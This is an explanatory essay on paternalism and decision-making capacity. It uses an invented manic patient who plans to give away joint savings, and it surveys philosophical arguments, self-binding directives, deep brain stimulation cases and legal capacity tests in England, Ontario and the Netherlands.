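# When to respect, persuade or override a person whose goals would harm them or others

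## The problem: helping someone whose goals would harm them

Helping people usually means getting them what they ask for. This becomes a problem when the request would injure them, defeat something else they want, or harm somebody else. Philosophers discuss the problem mainly under the heading of paternalism. Psychiatrists and judges face it when a patient refuses treatment, families when a relative mishandles money or drinks too much, and software designers when a user asks a program to help with a ruinous plan. Everyone in these situations has to decide when to go along with the person, when to argue, and whether it is ever right to stop them regardless.

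In one invented case, a man is in a manic episode. He has hardly slept for more than a week and feels better than he has in years. He wants to give all of his and his partner's savings to a stranger he has met who is starting a business. Half of the savings belong to his partner, who has not agreed. He also wants to keep his home and his marriage. He refuses the medication a psychiatrist has offered him because, as far as he can tell, nothing is wrong with him.

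The man is fictional, but his situation is realistic. Mania, the elevated phase of bipolar disorder, lasts at least a week and brings high or irritable mood, racing thoughts, exaggerated belief in one's own abilities and little need for sleep. *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* (Luksaite, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) describes spending that ranges from a few pairs of shoes to property bought at the risk of bankruptcy, and links mania to the breakdown of relationships. *Financial technologies (FinTech) for mental health* also describes hasty investments and risky business ventures, followed by regret and guilt. The man's good spirits are typical too. According to the clinical review *Bipolar Disorder*, manic patients often feel refreshed and in better shape than usual, and often do not notice that they are in trouble, so a helper cannot wait for him to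 sense that something is wrong.

His plan has two separate problems. The first is that his own goals conflict. His stated goal, meaning what he says he wants now, is to fund the business, but if he succeeds he will probably lose the house and perhaps the marriage, which he also wants. This conflict exists without bringing in anyone else's values. The second problem is that his partner would lose their half of the money. That loss is a side-effect, meaning a consequence of pursuing a goal but not part of the goal itself. He does not want to impoverish his partner, but his plan would do so even if it conflicted with none of his other goals.

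John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) explains why the partner's half needs separate treatment. Mill argued that an act is no longer a person's private affair once it breaks a definite obligation to someone else, and that the wrong is the breach rather than the folly. In his example, a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family deserves blame for failing them, and would deserve just as much if he had put the money into "the most prudent investment". On this reasoning, the partner has a complaint even if the stranger's business turns out to be excellent, and can press it without any inquiry into the man's state of mind.

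If the couple need both shares of the bank account to keep the house, though, losing his share would also harm his partner. In that case, less than half of the plan concerns only him.

### Comply, persuade or override

A helper can comply, which covers both making the transfer for him and standing aside while he makes it. A helper can also try persuasion: changing his mind with reasons or evidence that he can assess and reject, such as the stranger's accounts or the couple's mortgage statement. Telling him falsely that the stranger has a criminal record might work faster, but that is manipulation, influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or bypassing a person's judgement. (Philosophers dispute the exact definition.)

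The remaining response is to override him, which means acting against his stated goal without his consent. One kind of override only blocks his action. The bank can refuse the transfer, or the partner can move the money out of his reach, but he remains as convinced as before and can still complain, ring a lawyer, try another bank and argue his case. The other kind, called an involuntary modification, changes his mental state. A psychiatrist can give him medication against his will, and if the drug works, his wish to fund the business may itself fade.

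A block has to last as long as the wish does, and it prevents only the act it covers. A man whose account is frozen to stop a transfer can still borrow money. Medication, when it works, may prevent the transfer, the borrowing and later schemes all at once, but it acts on the judgement he would use to object to it.

Bennett (2018), in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, argued that this does make it worse in principle for convicted offenders whom a court orders to take behaviour-changing drugs. He built on the philosopher Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect", that relating to people as equals sometimes requires us not to examine the psychology behind their conduct, even when we could. Someone who works out which drug would improve another person's behaviour, and then administers it, no longer relates to that person in this way. Bennett confined the argument to people who are responsible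 for their crimes. He assumed that some coerced treatment of people with a diagnosis of insanity is legitimate, and he left open whether terrible consequences could ever outweigh the moral objection. The manic man may well not be responsible in Bennett's sense, so for him the argument is at most a reason to be more cautious about drugs than about freezing his accounts.

Patients' views of mania also complicate the idea that a doctor who ends an episode is giving the man back what he wants. In one survey that Luksaite and colleagues reviewed, 75 of 103 people with bipolar disorder would have removed the condition permanently if they could. Yet only one of the ten people in a relapse-prevention group wanted to stop the mania. The figures are compatible, since removing the disorder would also remove the depressions. A group of ten is also weak evidence. Still, the figures make it unsafe to assume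 that the man, once well, will be glad to have lost the episode, even if he might be glad that someone stopped the transfer.

European policy also treats confinement and medication as different measures. The Council of Europe's *Mental health care* page lists a draft protocol, still awaiting adoption, on "involuntary placement and involuntary treatment". In January 2026 the Council's Parliamentary Assembly gave a negative opinion on the draft, warning that codifying involuntary measures could hinder efforts to reduce coercion. In June the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)8* (2026), on respect for autonomy in mental healthcare. The recommendation reaffirms free and informed consent, but according to BMJ's *Can safeguards make psychiatric coercion harder to end?* (2026) it is not legally binding and does not prohibit every intervention without consent.

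### Paternalism and the unsafe bridge

Paternalism is interfering with a person against their will for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, if that person has not consented to it, and if whoever does it acts only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

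The word "only" makes Dworkin's definition hard to apply when motives are mixed. Suppose the partner asks the bank to freeze the joint account, partly for the man's sake and partly to protect the partner's own half. Dworkin raises this difficulty but does not resolve it. In the manic case, though, an override need not be paternalistic. Holding back the partner's half overrides the man's stated goal, but the justification is that the money belongs to someone else, whereas holding back his own half so that he does not ruin himself is paternalism.

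Soft paternalism is the view that such interference is permissible only when the person's choice is not sufficiently informed or voluntary. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes the test as whether the person chose the act "in a substantially voluntary way". Hard paternalism is the view that interference is sometimes permissible even when the choice is informed and voluntary. "Soft" refers to the condition for interfering, not how gently someone interferes, so a soft paternalist can approve of physical force.

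In Mill's example, someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill held that a passer-by may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wishes, and the man does not wish to fall into the water. The passer-by interferes with his action but serves his goal, which was to get across alive.

If the walker knows that the bridge will give way, grabbing him defeats his purpose instead of serving one he shares with the passer-by. In Dworkin's version, the walker speaks only Japanese, so the passer-by cannot explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge, and would let him go on if he knows and wants to die. A hard paternalist may keep holding him even then.

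Mill's bridge is certain to fail, but most risks are uncertain. Where there is only a danger of harm, he thought, only the person himself can judge whether the risk is worth running, and others should do no more than warn him. The risk to the savings is of this kind, since some businesses like the stranger's succeed. But Mill made an exception for a child, for someone delirious, and for someone in a state of excitement "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". A severe manic episode seems to qualify. If it does, the man's partner may do more than warn him; otherwise, in Mill's view, he may throw away his own share, however foolish that is. Warning him does not settle whether the exception applies, because a person can hear a warning, repeat it accurately and still be unable to weigh it.

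The qualification is part of Mill's wider harm principle, which holds that people may use force or social pressure on someone against his will only to prevent harm to others. Mill thought the person's own good was a reason to argue, plead and try to persuade him, but never enough to justify compelling him. The principle clearly allows others to protect the partner's half of the savings. Whether they may also protect the man's own half depends on how broadly the exception for impaired reflection applies. Soft and hard paternalists disagree about whether anyone may override a person whose ability to decide is unimpaired.

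None of this shows whether the man is mistaken about facts or about values. Dworkin distinguishes a weak paternalist, who would correct only poor means to a person's own ends, from a strong one, who would also correct the ends. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who jumps from a window believing that he will float to the ground, but may not restrain one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Our man might believe that the business will double his money and pay off the house, which is an error about means. Or he might believe that backing a stranger's dream matters more than having a house at all. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether value judgements like this are mistaken by a standard within the person's own evaluative outlook, including that of a "true" or "ideal" self, or only by a standard from outside it. If the man has spent twenty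 years paying for that house, that is some evidence that he is mistaken by his own standard.

### Rules with numbers in them

Mill restricted the harm principle to people whose faculties are mature, which excluded anyone "below the age which the law may fix". The age is a parameter, an adjustable value in a decision rule, and Mill did not specify it. If it is set at 18, others may override a person for his own good until his eighteenth birthday but not afterwards. Raising it to 21 would let them override people between 18 and 21 as well, without changing the wording of the rule.

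People develop judgement at different ages, so any age limit for making one's own decisions will be wrong for some of them. A lower limit leaves more unready people to their own mistakes, while a higher one puts more capable people under someone else's control. Whoever sets the limit is choosing how much of each error to accept. An age limit is crude, but people can see what it is and argue for a different one.

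An age limit is a threshold, but a parameter can also be a weight, which sets how much one consideration counts against another. In *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, a mailing-list post about the design of an AI system, Freeman (2007) gave the system separate multipliers for helping and harming people, and guessed that harm should count about ten times as much. An autonomy weight works similarly within one person's life. It is the number of units of expected benefit needed to justify one unit of loss, where the loss is judged by the person's own present goals. With a weight of one, a helper would stop the man whenever the expected benefit to him exceeded the loss, while with a very large weight the helper would almost never stop him. People disagree about whether anyone can measure such units, or should try.

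### The order of the decision

Whether to medicate the man depends on several other questions, which a helper should usually answer first. In an emergency, the helper may have to act before answering them. If the transfer goes out this afternoon, the bank may have to hold it first and ask questions afterwards, much as the passer-by grabs the walker. Otherwise, the helper should ask the following questions in order.

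1. Whose goal is it? The man's considered goal is what he would want after informed reflection, by his own standards, and it may not be what he is asking for today. The partner's goals need separate attention.
2. Can he make this decision? Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, so he might be able to choose where to live and still be unable to decide about the savings this week.
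3. How large is the harm, how likely is it, and who bears it? A gift that he can reclaim next month is a smaller matter than one that he cannot.
4. Which means would prevent it? If a week's delay on the transfer would be enough, the case for compulsory medication has to rest on something other than the money.
5. How much weight should his present wishes have against the expected benefit of stopping him?
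6. Who will check afterwards whether the override was right, and against what standard? The man's own later opinion is an obvious place to look, but if the override was a drug, the treatment may have helped to form that opinion.

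## Finding out which goals are the person's own

The man wants both to fund the stranger's business and to keep his house. Both wishes are his in the sense that he has them, so a helper who means to serve his goals still has to choose between them. Some philosophers would look at how he regards his own wishes. Others would ask what he would want if he knew more, or how he came to have these wishes. Mania adds the problem that he probably wanted something different last month.

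### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict has two conflicting first-order desires, or desires to do or have something: he wants the drug and he wants to stay off it. He also wants the desire to stay off it to be the one that moves him, which is a second-order desire, or a desire about his desires. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say he was moved by "a force other than his own", a phrase quoted in notes on the paper from Pomona College. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", an addict who has the same two first-order desires but does not care which one wins.

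The unwilling addict is an easy case for a helper, because hiding his drugs frustrates a desire he disowns.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is only one more desire. The addict might be ashamed of his craving and also ashamed of being conventional enough to mind it. A third-order desire would then have to settle the matter, and a fourth if he is divided about that. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and answered that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. Watson thought this arbitrary, since it does not explain why a commitment has more authority than a craving. He proposed looking instead at what the person judges worth having, which may differ from what the person most strongly wants.

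For a helper, the regress matters less than the fact that Frankfurt's test finds a conflict only if the person is at odds with himself. The manic man is not, because he wants to give the money away and is delighted to want it. He resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, who would try to revive his craving if it faded. The test works for someone who says "don't let me do this", but it is little use when an illness has changed both a person's desires and his opinion of them.

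### What a better-informed self would advise

In Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie, "Lonnie-Plus", who knows everything about Lonnie's body, history and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

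On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want in Lonnie's actual position. This can differ from what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself, since he may not be thirsty. The considered goal, which requires only informed reflection, is a more modest version of the same idea.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that an adviser with full information may no longer resemble the person he advises. The adviser would have to know what it is like to live each life open to that person, such as a monk's or a gambler's. Learning all that would change him a great deal, and the original person could fairly ask why this stranger's preferences should govern his life. David Sobel had also raised difficulties with full information in 1994. Some lives, such as a sheltered religious life, may be impossible to appreciate from the inside for anyone who knows the alternatives.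 An adviser with perfect faculties might also regard an ordinary life as most people regard life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that his actual self would be better off dead.

These are serious problems for a theory of what makes a whole life go well, but a helper needs much less than such a theory. If someone tells the man that the stranger has been bankrupt twice, he is still recognisably the same man, with the same tastes and loyalties, and he is better placed to decide. So the helper can tell him just the facts that bear on this decision and leave his values as they are.

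The modest version also has a weakness, because the helper picks the facts. A partner who dislikes the stranger will think first of the bankruptcies and may not think of the one business that did well. Helpers can also easily mistake their own opinions for those of the informed self. A claim about what the man "would really want" deserves trust only if something in his past conduct could have shown it to be wrong.

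### Wanting little because little was on offer

Sometimes the way a preference formed gives reason to doubt that it is the person's own. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to what is available without the person noticing. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one can get, which he thought compatible with autonomy.

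Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described badly malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. By her account, they did not think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme gave them a point of comparison, and then they began to protest. Nussbaum concluded that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to what they are owed. She drew up a list of basic capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that governments should secure whether or not anyone asks for them.

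Discounting a preference because the person is deprived risks letting outsiders dismiss what deprived people say. The wishes of the poorest people would count least, and a woman who insisted that she was content would only supply more evidence that she had adapted. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Uma Narayan discussed women in a Sufi community in Delhi who veiled and lived in seclusion. Their options were poor, but they had thought about them. They could describe the drawbacks of this life in detail, and they accepted it for practical reasons, given what they stood to lose otherwise. Outsiders often show the same disbelief when disabled people say that their lives go well.

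A helper can partly test whether a goal is the person's own by adding an option and seeing whether her preference changes. This resembles Nussbaum's view that governments should provide capabilities and leave people free not to use them, as when a village gets a clean well but nobody has to drink from it. Adding an option takes nothing away from the person, but she may need time before she trusts it.

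Nothing suggests that deprivation produced the manic man's plan, but it may have shaped his partner's response to it. Suppose the partner says, "Let him have my half, I don't mind," after years in which objecting never made any difference. Before relying on that answer, the bank could offer the partner a separate account and ask again with the man out of the room.

### Margo and the earlier self

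The most famous case of a conflict between a person's earlier and later wishes concerns a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, visited her regularly and wrote about her in 1991 under the name Margo. She read mystery novels, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier asking doctors not to treat her for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. In his hypothetical, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

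Dworkin thought that respect for Margo's autonomy required the doctors to follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, in things that are pleasant to do or feel, from critical interests, in having a life that is good by one's own convictions. Margo still has experiential interests, and treatment would serve them. But Dworkin thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. Margo can no longer take a view of her life as a whole, so he gave authority to the document she signed when she still could. He allowed that others might still find it unforgivable to let such a contented woman die, but thought that if they treated her for that reason, they should admit they were violating her autonomy.

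Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that Margo's present interests should come first. Margo enjoys her life now, and following her directive would end it for the sake of convictions she no longer holds. Dresser doubted that most people plan their lives as the coherent stories Dworkin described. She also doubted that people who sign advance directives know what they are refusing. Many expect dementia to be miserable, but for Margo it was not. This last objection seems the hardest to answer, because nobody can experience dementia before writing the directive.

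Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She agreed with Dworkin that autonomy requires more than having desires, but denied that it requires a grasp of one's whole life. In her view, it is enough to value something, which means thinking it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. A woman who has forgotten her daughter's wedding may still believe that a good mother looks forward to her daughter's visits. Jaworska argued that many patients keep this ability well into dementia, although they need help to act on what they value. Their present wishes, she concluded, then have a claim to respect as autonomous wishes.

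The answer for Margo then depends on whether she still values something in her present life, which a short portrait cannot show. If she does, the old document conflicts with an autonomous person's wishes. If she has only pleasures left, Jaworska's argument gives no reason to set the document aside, and the case for the antibiotics rests on her happiness.

### Asking in advance to be overruled

Unlike dementia, an episode of mania ends. Someone who has had several episodes knows from experience what it is like to be manic and to be well, so Dresser's complaint about ignorance has much less force. Some people use that knowledge to write a self-binding directive, in which they ask clinicians to admit or treat them in a future episode even though they expect to refuse at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while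 the Sirens sang.

A self-binding directive has to specify when it takes effect. The usual trigger is a loss of decision-making capacity, but *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) lists proposals that would instead use the level of risk, or put the person's long-term values ahead of those she holds when unwell. The most controversial proposal would apply the directive whether or not she still has capacity. An early trigger risks forcing treatment on someone who has sensibly changed her mind, but a late one may come after her money is gone.

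Deciding when a person can revoke the directive is difficult for a similar reason. If any refusal cancelled it, the directive would be useless, since a refusal is what it anticipates, but if nothing could cancel it, she could never change her mind. The natural compromise is to let her withdraw it for as long as she has capacity. *Consent in flux* (2026) defends the same rule for people who agreed in advance to have a brain implant removed. It argues that the earlier agreement should not automatically override a person's later preference if she is still competent.

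Dutch law on compulsory mental healthcare lets a patient decide in advance, through a self-binding declaration, when such care becomes necessary. Normally the people around a patient initiate a request for compulsory care. According to the mental health provider GGZ Oost Brabant (2024), the person must be at least 16, and an independent expert must confirm that she understands the declaration and can foresee its consequences. She writes it with the clinician responsible for her care. They and the medical director sign it, and the director sends a copy to the public prosecutor, according to a factsheet from Fivoor (2020), another provider. She can change or withdraw it in the meantime. The declaration does not itself authorise force, and clinicians apply for a care authorisation only when compulsory care has to begin.

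Other countries give such requests less support. In England and Wales they have no specific legal backing, so the professionals who decide on detention can consider a directive but don't have to follow it. Switzerland introduced binding advance directives in 2013, but its doctors may depart from one if they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. That exception is poorly suited to a directive whose purpose is to override the patient's current wishes.

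Gergel and colleagues studied attitudes to self-binding through a survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to 20,134 people in October 2017. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it. The researchers also analysed 565 written explanations. Of the 463 respondents who explained why they supported self-binding, 411 gave distorted thinking during illness as a reason. Of the 65 who explained why they rejected it, 26 maintained that their thinking when unwell was still valid. One of these 26 wrote of enjoying mania and getting important things done during it.

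The response rate, carers included, was under 6%, and people already interested in advance planning were probably more likely to reply. The wording may also have increased support. The question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, then asked whether a care plan should hold even if the person no longer agrees with it, without mentioning force. However, many respondents knew from experience what force involves. A third of those who gave explanations had been compulsorily detained, and the proportion was higher among supporters (36%) than opponents (25%).

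*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) follows one such directive through a real crisis. "Jessica", a mother in her fifties with four previous admissions, was about to start a new job and feared losing it to another episode. The signs of mania she listed would fit the invented man well: spending a lot of money, not sleeping, and inviting "random people" into her life. She asked to be admitted to hospital if she became psychotically manic.

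When she began to relapse, Jessica initially supported the document. As her mania grew worse, she rejected it, saying she had written it while depressed. Her argument was good and partly true, because the team had postponed a drafting meeting when her mood dropped. But the document also included her own note that the depression had lifted and a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity at the time. She was then detained. Almost a year later, she said that staff should follow the plan she made when well, though approval given after treatment raises its own questions.

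One clause in Jessica's plan avoided the conflict between her two states. She knew that when manic she would stop taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, because it made her gain weight. So the plan warned against it and recommended drugs she was more likely to accept even when manic.

At least 13 professionals dealt with Jessica on her way into hospital, but only two used her directive to plan her treatment. Both had worked in a team with psychiatrists from the project. The directive was in her electronic record under an alert that staff must read it, so better storage alone would not have solved the problem. Stephenson and colleagues chose her case partly because it showed self-binding clearly and she was keen to publish it, so it is evidence that a directive can work but little guide to how often directives do.

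### The patient with two states

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a harder case. A 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease had received deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes pass a current into the brain to relieve problems with movement. Three years later the stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that relieved these symptoms without making him manic.

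The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind if the stimulation was off, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move, if it was on. Somebody had to decide which state he should be in when he chose. His doctors considered him competent only with the stimulation off, so they asked him then. He chose to have it on and accept the mania. As he wished, he went to a chronic ward of the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment.

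His choice resembles a Ulysses contract with the usual request reversed, since he used his clear periods to ask for mania, whereas Jessica used hers to ask for an end to it. Anyone who assumed that a person's considered goal must be to stay sane would have misunderstood his.

There are still two reasons to be uneasy about his decision. He made it while unable to get out of bed, and may have given immobility more weight than he would have if he had been comfortable. He also gave up the ability to reconsider competently. The doctors could partly restore that ability by turning the stimulation down from time to time and asking him again, though this would make him immobile for a while. His answers would at least show whether his choice lasted.

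In *Authenticity or autonomy?*, Kraemer (2013) read the case as a dilemma between those two values. In her view, the man was autonomous only with the device off, but he might have felt more himself with it on. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* criticises this reading as speculative because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation and not on anything the patient said. The criticism seems fair, since wanting to walk is enough to explain his choice.

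In a later article, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017), Leentjens, who was lead author of the case report, and the ethicists Horstkötter and de Wert also play down the search for a true self. People revise their understanding of who they are after a divorce or a bereavement, and nobody thinks that wrong in itself. They think the ethics depend on whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating.

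The doctors could at least rely on the one state in which the patient was competent. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) discusses patients who are competent in both states but want different things in each. In its invented example, Ruth has bowel cancer and a stimulator that lowers her mood. When the stimulator is on, she declines a demanding operation that might remove the cancer, but she feels able to face the operation when it is off.

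Meier and D'Sa consider several options. Doctors could follow the choice she makes in her usual state, since she will probably live with the result in that state, but her device settings may change later. They could follow her latest decision, as medicine normally does, but that might reflect only an hour in an unfamiliar state. Following her earliest decision would be no less arbitrary, and she would have had the least time to think about it. They could also record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. This would be the most thorough method and the slowest, and it might still end in disagreement, as she has no neutral state from which to judge. Or they could redesign the treatment until she accepts it in both states, provided that this leaves her a real choice. Meier and D'Sa do not choose among these options, but they insist that a competent patient may refuse to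 have the device switched at all.

### Whose plan is the transfer?

Nobody can pause the manic man's episode to ask him about the savings, so the closest substitute is evidence from when he was well.

The best evidence would be something he wrote himself. Gergel (2025), in *Advance Choice Documents*, recommends that people with fluctuating mental illness record their wishes about money as well as treatment. Suppose that after an earlier episode he had written, "If I have stopped sleeping and want to give away a large sum, hold the money until I have been well for a month." His helper would know what he wanted done about a transfer like this one, and would only have to check that he was well when he wrote the instruction and had not withdrawn it while well. If he now says he was depressed when he wrote it, the helper should look into that claim, as Jessica's clinicians could, before dismissing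 it as a symptom.

Without a document, the helper has to work from his history. He paid for the house for years. If he also turned down risky investments and never mentioned wanting to back a business, the plan probably came from the manic episode. But if he had talked for years about helping someone start a company and had put money aside for it, mania might have changed only the timing and the amount, and when well he might still want to give a smaller sum from his own half. His partner is likely to know which is true but also stands to lose money, so bank records and old messages are a useful check.

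If the evidence favours keeping the house, the helper has good reason to think that this is the man's considered goal and that delaying the transfer would serve him better than going through with it. The same evidence does not establish what he would want done about the mania.

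## Judging whether the person can make the decision

The man's history may show that he would want to keep the house, but that alone gives nobody the authority to stop him giving away his half of the savings. People often act against their considered goals. In many legal systems, others may take over a decision for someone's own good only if he lacks the capacity to make it. Whether anyone may ever override a person who has capacity is a later question. Because capacity is specific to a decision, the man needs separate assessments for the gift and the medication.

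### Four abilities

Clinicians usually look for the four abilities described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*. The person must be able to understand the relevant facts, appreciate that they apply to his or her own situation, reason with them to compare the options, and express a choice. Some stroke patients can think clearly but cannot express a choice.

A lack of appreciation is the easiest of these problems to miss. In an example based on a real case, an elderly woman with dementia can repeat that her feet are gangrenous and that her surgeons want to amputate them because she may otherwise die, but she then talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. Similarly, the manic man might explain accurately that new businesses often fail but not believe that this one could.

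The most widely used test is an interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T, which Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum developed with a colleague in the 1990s. The clinician tells the patient about his disorder and the proposed treatment, then asks him to explain them in his own words, say whether he thinks they apply to him, and compare the options. The clinician scores each item 0, 1 or 2, up to a maximum of 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. There is no total score and no pass mark. A clinician could reasonably conclude that a patient lacks capacity if he gets no points for appreciation, even if he gets all 16 for the other three abilities. The interview concerns treatment, so it would help assess the man's capacity to refuse medication but not his capacity to make the gift.

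Assessors are supposed to judge how someone reaches a decision, not which decision they reach. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion and dies may have reasoned soundly from her beliefs. A psychiatric diagnosis doesn't prove that someone is unable to decide either. An English court found that a man with paranoid schizophrenia had the capacity to refuse amputation of his gangrenous foot.

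### Re C, and the tests in England and Ontario

C was a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who lived in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. When his foot became gangrenous, a surgeon put his chance of surviving without an amputation at about 15%. C refused the amputation but accepted more limited treatment, which removed the immediate danger. The hospital would not promise that it wouldn't amputate in future, so he went to court.

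In *Re C* (1994), C falsely believed that he had had a great international career as a doctor. The judge asked whether C could take in and remember the information about his treatment, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. The judge found that he could, and barred the hospital from amputating without his written consent. The delusion did not remove C's capacity because it did not stop him believing what the surgeon told him about his foot. The manic man's conviction that he is well casts more doubt on his capacity, at least to decide about medication, because whether he is ill is one of the facts he has to weigh.

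The test in England and Wales now comes from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. A person cannot make a decision if he is unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his choice. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. He counts as understanding it if he can follow an explanation suited to his circumstances, such as one in simple language, and retaining it only briefly may be enough. Belief is no longer a separate requirement, but some researchers think that "use" covers appreciation, since people do not use information they reject.

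The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, a requirement the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call the "diagnostic test". A gullible man with no such impairment could therefore make the same gift and still have capacity under the Act.

Ontario's Health Care Consent Act has a shorter test. A person is capable if he can understand the relevant information and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding or not deciding. The test does not mention mental impairment. The Act covers treatment, admission to care facilities and personal assistance, so the test would apply to decisions about the man's medication but not his savings.

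The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted the Ontario test in *Starson v. Swayze* (2003). Scott Starson, who had bipolar disorder and a serious interest in physics, refused medication because he thought it would dull his mind. The court upheld his right to refuse by six votes to three. The majority held that a patient need not agree with his diagnosis or call his condition an illness, but must be able to recognise that its effects may apply to him. They also held that the tribunal, which had found Starson incapable, should have considered only his capacity, not what would be best for him.

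What a patient must appreciate is still disputed. In *Ohenhen v. Klukach* (Ontario Superior Court of Justice, 2025), a man challenged a finding that he lacked the capacity to refuse antipsychotic drugs. He argued that the tribunal had misapplied the second half of the test when it assessed his ability to foresee what would happen if he stopped taking the drugs.

### How many patients lack capacity, and whether assessors agree

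Incapacity is common but not universal on psychiatric wards. Gareth Owen and colleagues studied 350 consecutive admissions to a London psychiatric hospital and reported in 2008 that 60% lacked the capacity to decide about their treatment. The figure was 86% among detained patients, so about one in seven of them could have made the decision themselves. Among voluntary patients it was 39%, and these patients were going along with treatment to which they could not validly consent.

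Owen's team found that incapacity was especially common in mania and psychosis. It is less common in depression. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes a 1995 study by Grisso and Appelbaum in which 22 of 92 people in hospital with major depression had impaired understanding, appreciation or reasoning. Half of the 22 had impaired appreciation.

Trained assessors who use a structured interview usually agree on whether a person can make a decision. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Ruth Cairns and colleagues (2005) had two interviewers see 55 psychiatric inpatients separately, up to a week apart, and found a kappa of 0.82 for their yes-or-no judgments. In a study of patients in a secure hospital, *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, kappa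 was above 0.946, but the assessors interviewed patients jointly, so they were scoring the same answers.

Ordinary practice looks less reliable. The review *What is best practice when conducting the decision-making capacity* covered 13 hospital studies and found that doctors usually relied on an informal interview, with an error rate of up to 58%. It found no gold standard test, so "error" can only mean disagreement with the method each study treated as correct.

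Assessors can also disagree when given the same information. In a Japanese survey, *Indications for involuntary hospitalization for refusal of treatment in severe anorexia nervosa*, 73 members of mental health review boards read about one patient who was refusing treatment. Eight thought the patient had full capacity, 40 thought it was partly impaired but good, and 25 thought it was lacking. Of the 48 who found that the patient had capacity, 40 still would not have respected the refusal.

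### Demanding more ability for riskier choices

These abilities come in degrees, but an assessor has to answer yes or no, so someone has to set a threshold. In the 1980s, several American writers proposed that the threshold should rise with the risk. The philosopher James Drane described three levels. A patient who accepts a safe and effective treatment for a serious illness need only be aware of her situation and agree. If the benefits are less certain, she must understand the options and choose between them. To refuse a treatment that would save her life, she must appreciate what refusal means and give reasons that make sense in light of her own beliefs.

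Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar scale without fixed levels. They argued that capacity tests exist to balance a person's freedom to choose against her welfare, and that the right balance depends on how much harm the choice might do. A low threshold for small decisions lets confused people make them for themselves, which a single high threshold would prevent.

*Risk and Capacity* (Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, 2023) gives an example similar to the manic man's. Two people recovering from head injuries each want to make a risky investment, one with a tiny fraction of his savings and the other with nearly everything he has. Even if their abilities are identical, the sliding scale might allow the first investment and block the second.

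Elyn Saks, a legal scholar, asked in 1991 who decides what counts as harm. The manic man would say the real harm is missing the chance of a lifetime. If the assessor measures risk by her own values, he has to pass a harder test because he disagrees with her. The assessor could reduce this problem by measuring risk against what he valued when he was well, but she would then need the evidence about his history before setting the threshold.

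### Able to accept but unable to refuse

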